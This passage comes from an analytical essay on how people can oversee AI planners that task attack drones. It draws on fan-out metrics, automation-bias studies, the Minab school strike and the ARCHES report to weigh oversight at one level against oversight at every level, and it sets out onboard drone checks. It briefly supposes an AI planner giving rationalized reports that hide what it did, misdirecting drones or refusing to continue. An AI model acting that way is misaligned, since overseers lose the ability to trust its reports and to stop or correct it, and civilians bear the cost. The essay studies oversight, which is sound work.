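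Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, presents this speed as an achievement, saying in Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning* that planning took a fraction of the time it would have taken in earlier conflicts of this scale. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small", so mistakes will follow.

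The limit of 86 seconds per target assumes one reviewer, but a large headquarters has many. Spending thirty minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 63 people could cover in one eight-hour shift. The tempo alone therefore doesn't prove that reviews in Iran were hasty. But the same tempo is a serious problem for proposals to have one officer oversee one planner, because that officer would have to make the decisions one after another. At the bridge, the scout reported the column at 02:50 and drone 23 launched at 02:55. An officer approving all twelve taskings in those five minutes would have had at most 25 seconds for each.

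Robotics researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots one person can supervise. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). It depends on the neglect time $NT$, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and the interaction time $IT$, which is how long a person needs to attend to it:

$$\text{fan-out}=\frac{NT}{IT}+1$$

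Suppose a scout drone can fly for five minutes unattended and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time. Its fan-out is 300/30 + 1 = 11. With eleven scouts, the operator finishes with the last one just as the first needs attention again.

The formula is optimistic because it assumes that robots need help one at a time. Mary Cummings and other researchers later added the time a robot spends waiting while the operator is busy. Adding an average wait of 30 seconds to the interaction time lowers the fan-out to 300/60 + 1 = 6. Attacks are even harder to oversee because the demands arrive together. If an operator needs 10 seconds to check the camera image before each dive, and twelve drones dive within the same minute, the operator can check only six of them.

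A planner seems to remove this limit. Suppose it produces a new plan every ten minutes and an officer takes two minutes to review each one. The planner then runs for eight minutes between reviews, so its fan-out is 8/2 + 1 = 5, and one officer could supervise five planners. With forty drones per planner, that makes 200 drones. The formula doesn't include the number of drones, so each planner could also have 400.

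However, fan-out measures how many machines a person can keep working, not how many mistakes the person will catch. If each plan contains forty taskings, the officer's two minutes allow three seconds per tasking. The officer could notice that the whole plan covers the wrong road, but would be much less likely to notice that one of the forty taskings has the wrong rule about cars.

### Why people approve bad recommendations

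Even an officer with plenty of time may defer to the planner. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations or to overlook what it doesn't report. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) demonstrated both in a simulated flight task, where some participants had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants missed events when the aid didn't prompt them, and followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

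Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a military setting. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice that supposedly came from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

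A two-day course on a new planner might leave officers with the level of knowledge at which people trust AI most. However, Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already had different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone. Their subjects were members of the public, and no one would die if they misidentified an aircraft.

People sometimes trust humans more than machines, as they did with intelligence officers in an experiment that the Carnegie Endowment described. So we can't safely assume that officers will approve everything a planner proposes, or that they'll be suitably sceptical of it.

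The officer's job is harder when errors are rare. If a planner gets 2% of its plans wrong, 20 of every 1,000 are wrong and 980 are sound. A good officer who stops 90% of the wrong plans but also, out of caution, 5% of the sound ones would stop 18 wrong plans and 49 sound ones. Nearly three-quarters of the interventions would be unnecessary, and a commander who has lost 49 good opportunities may well press the officer to approve more plans.

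An armed force could measure how well its officers resist this pressure. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them, and the force could insert wrong plans into exercises in the same way. If officers caught only half of them, the force would know not to rely on their approval to stop wrong plans.

### The school at Minab

The most serious recent failure of target review happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, when a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor. American officials confirmed in news reports that the United States was involved, but the government had not directly accepted blame by July.

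The school building had once stood inside a compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that a wall between the school and the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website. In *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, Chennamkulath (2026) relays Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's investigation. Separate entrances, a playground and sports markings had been visible from above for years. At least some American analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody had added them to the main targeting database, which still listed a military site.

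People familiar with the case disagree about what mattered most, or at least emphasise different things:

- Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's own target-development software, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
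- The Pentagon's review reportedly blamed cuts in the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, along with outdated intelligence and reliance on Palantir's system (IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026)).
- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision. Both accounts come from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
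- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Most of these accounts are compatible. If the database listed the school as a Guard Corps facility and Maven recommended it on that basis, the software may have worked as Palantir designed it. The recommendation was still wrong, and the people who should have questioned it lacked the time, staff or inclination to do so.

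Outsiders can't determine how much each failure contributed, because the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the strike had hit the site of the school.

It is also unclear how much a language model contributed to the Minab strike. The New York Times (2026) reports that investigators examined whether AI models were to blame, and that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly. Minab is therefore weak evidence about how a planner reasons, but much better evidence about oversight, because if Petraeus is right, a human made the decision at the top and the school was still hit.

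Overwhelmed people also make such mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies current practice can produce the same errors faster. Lewis worries more about whether anyone checks the result afterwards than about whether a person or a machine decides.

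### People at the top or at every level

The analysts who noticed the playground worked well below the officers who approved the strike, which is an argument for having people at more than one level. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a report on research that could reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, describes the same choice, though it does not discuss weapons. In its hypothetical hierarchy, AI systems at each level report to the level above and send it questions when they are unsure. People could answer only the questions that reach the top, or they could work at all or most levels.

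Critch and Krueger lean towards having people at every level, because existing laws and habits of accountability suit hierarchies of people, and because those people keep valuable skills. They compare this to financial auditing. California's tax board could never inspect every charity itself, so larger charities have to pay independent accountants to audit them. Adding levels of people similarly increases the number of machines that can be supervised. If each person can oversee five others or five machines, 25 people can oversee 125 machines, with five people above them and one at the top.

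At the bridge, the officer at the planner might have assistants who each watch six drones, the most one person can check in the minute of the attack. Two assistants could cover the first twelve drones, and seven could cover all forty. They would be well placed to see a drone diving at a tractor. But they would need live video from every drone, which requires a far better link than sending the planner's taskings does, and jamming would cut off the video before the taskings. Seven assistants would also more than offset the six people that Swarmer's software saves in a strike crew.

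Each person might also assume that another has done the checking. The officer could approve a doubtful plan because the assistants will see the targets, while the assistants let the drones dive because the officer approved the plan. To avoid this, each person needs a specific question to answer and the power to stop the attack. Analysts spotted the changes at Minab, but their information never entered the main database and so did not stop the attack.

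Critch and Krueger foresee several ways in which a layered system could fail. An institution might employ too few people in order to work faster or avoid accountability. The people might be uncomfortable reporting a danger that has no precedent. The machines' reports might be "rationalizations" that don't reflect what the machines did. The reported staff cuts at the Pentagon closely match the first of these failures, which is worrying.

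As a compromise, people could watch for unusual behaviour without checking each decision. Feldman and colleagues propose teams of human operators, helped by AI, who look for patterns that suggest a weapon system is going wrong. Drones bunching over the western road would be such a pattern, and an operator could spot it without reading any taskings. Davidovic would reply that these operators judge whether the machines are performing as expected, not whether the strike is right. If a planner deliberately sent every drone to the same lawful-looking but mistaken target, there might be no unusual pattern to spot.

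### Checks below the planner

Drones can also carry checks of their own. Each of the four below would catch a different error at the bridge:

| Check | An error it catches | An error it misses | If the link is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard limits, such as a permitted area that technicians load before the flight | The planner marks the western road, which lies outside the area | The planner marks the wrong stretch of the eastern road | It still works if the drone knows its position |
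| Expiry time | A late drone would strike once the vehicles are among the refugees | The target was wrong from the start | It still works, using the drone's own clock |
| Abort signal | A scout sees at 02:58 that the vehicles are friendly | Nobody notices the mistake in time | It fails, unless losing the link also makes the drone turn away |
| Second target check | The first recognition model takes a tractor for a tank | The tank is real but its crew has surrendered | It works on board, but not if headquarters has to see the image |

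Onboard limits restrain the planner only if somebody else sets them. The planner wrote the area, the expiry time and the minimum score into drone 23's tasking, so if it had chosen the wrong road, the area would have covered that road. An officer could instead have technicians load a wider permitted area that covers the last 4 kilometres of the eastern road and excludes the western one. The drone would then reject any tasking outside that area. The officer would need an accurate map, and the boundary would need a margin for navigation error. If a drone without satellite navigation misjudges its position by 2% of the distance it has flown, it could be 180 metres off after 9 kilometres.

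Drone 23's tasking expired too late. The front of the column was due to leave the marked stretch at 03:02, but the tasking lasted until 03:10. For most of those eight extra minutes, the drone could only have attacked some other tracked vehicle that came along, such as an armoured ambulance. An expiry of 03:04 would have allowed for a short delay.

In the second attack, the drones are due at 03:08, just before the vehicles reach the refugees. A drone delayed a minute by a headwind would arrive as the two groups meet. If its order expired at 03:08:30, it would turn away, even if jamming had cut off its communications.

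Abort signals let humans respond to news that arrives after launch, but only while the weapons can receive them. Feldman and colleagues warn that a swarm that loses its communications might attack undesignated targets or its own members. Their evidence is an analogy with the elephants of the Persian king Darius, which lashed out in all directions after losing their handlers in 331 BC. They recommend detecting such failures and disengaging the weapons, but a drone that has lost its link can't receive an order to disengage.

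The designers could instead have the drone strike only if it had received a signed message to continue within, say, the last 30 seconds, so that losing the link stopped the attack. An enemy could then protect the column with a jammer. The commander might accept that for the second attack, with 200 refugees nearby, but not for the first, when the road looked clear. In either case, the officer needs a transmitter and a signing key that don't depend on the planner. Otherwise, the officer can't send the abort signal if the planner crashes or refuses to continue.

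A second target check is more useful the more it differs from the first. It could use another company's recognition model, a heat sensor instead of a camera, or a list of friendly positions that the planner can't edit. For a building, a person could spend a few minutes looking at a new satellite image, which would probably have been enough at Minab.

The check will also sometimes reject real targets. If it rejects one tank in ten, and the rejections are independent, two drones sent after the same tank would both turn away only 1% of the time, a rate most commanders could accept.

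None of these checks would by itself have protected the refugees, because no rule covered people on foot. The checks work well for keeping a drone to earlier decisions, but they do little about a decision that was bad when the planner made it. The officer still has to catch those bad decisions.

### When oversight of the planner could be enough

An armed force could reasonably rely on people at the planner alone, with only automatic checks on the drones, if several conditions held:

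- The officer can look at evidence that the planner didn't select, such as the scouts' raw video, recent images and a list of protected places that other people maintain.
- The drones accept only taskings with the officer's own signature. If the officer runs out of time, the attack waits.
- The number of attacks depends on how fast officers can check them. If a careful check takes four minutes, one officer approves at most fifteen plans an hour.
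- When the link fails, limits that the planner can't change hold the drones to what the officer approved.
- The armed force inserts wrong plans into exercises to see how many its officers catch, and examines the results of real strikes.

The first attack at the bridge could meet these conditions. The officer could check the one road and the one group of six vehicles against the scout's own pictures in four minutes, if the officer is awake at 02:50 and isn't also watching four other planners.

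The second attack probably couldn't. The officer would have two minutes to decide whether to strike two vehicles closing on 200 people. If that isn't long enough, the drones stay on the ground and the vehicles cross the bridge. A commander who wants to rely on the officer has to accept that result beforehand, because if the officer is never allowed to let a target escape, the officer can only approve the strike.
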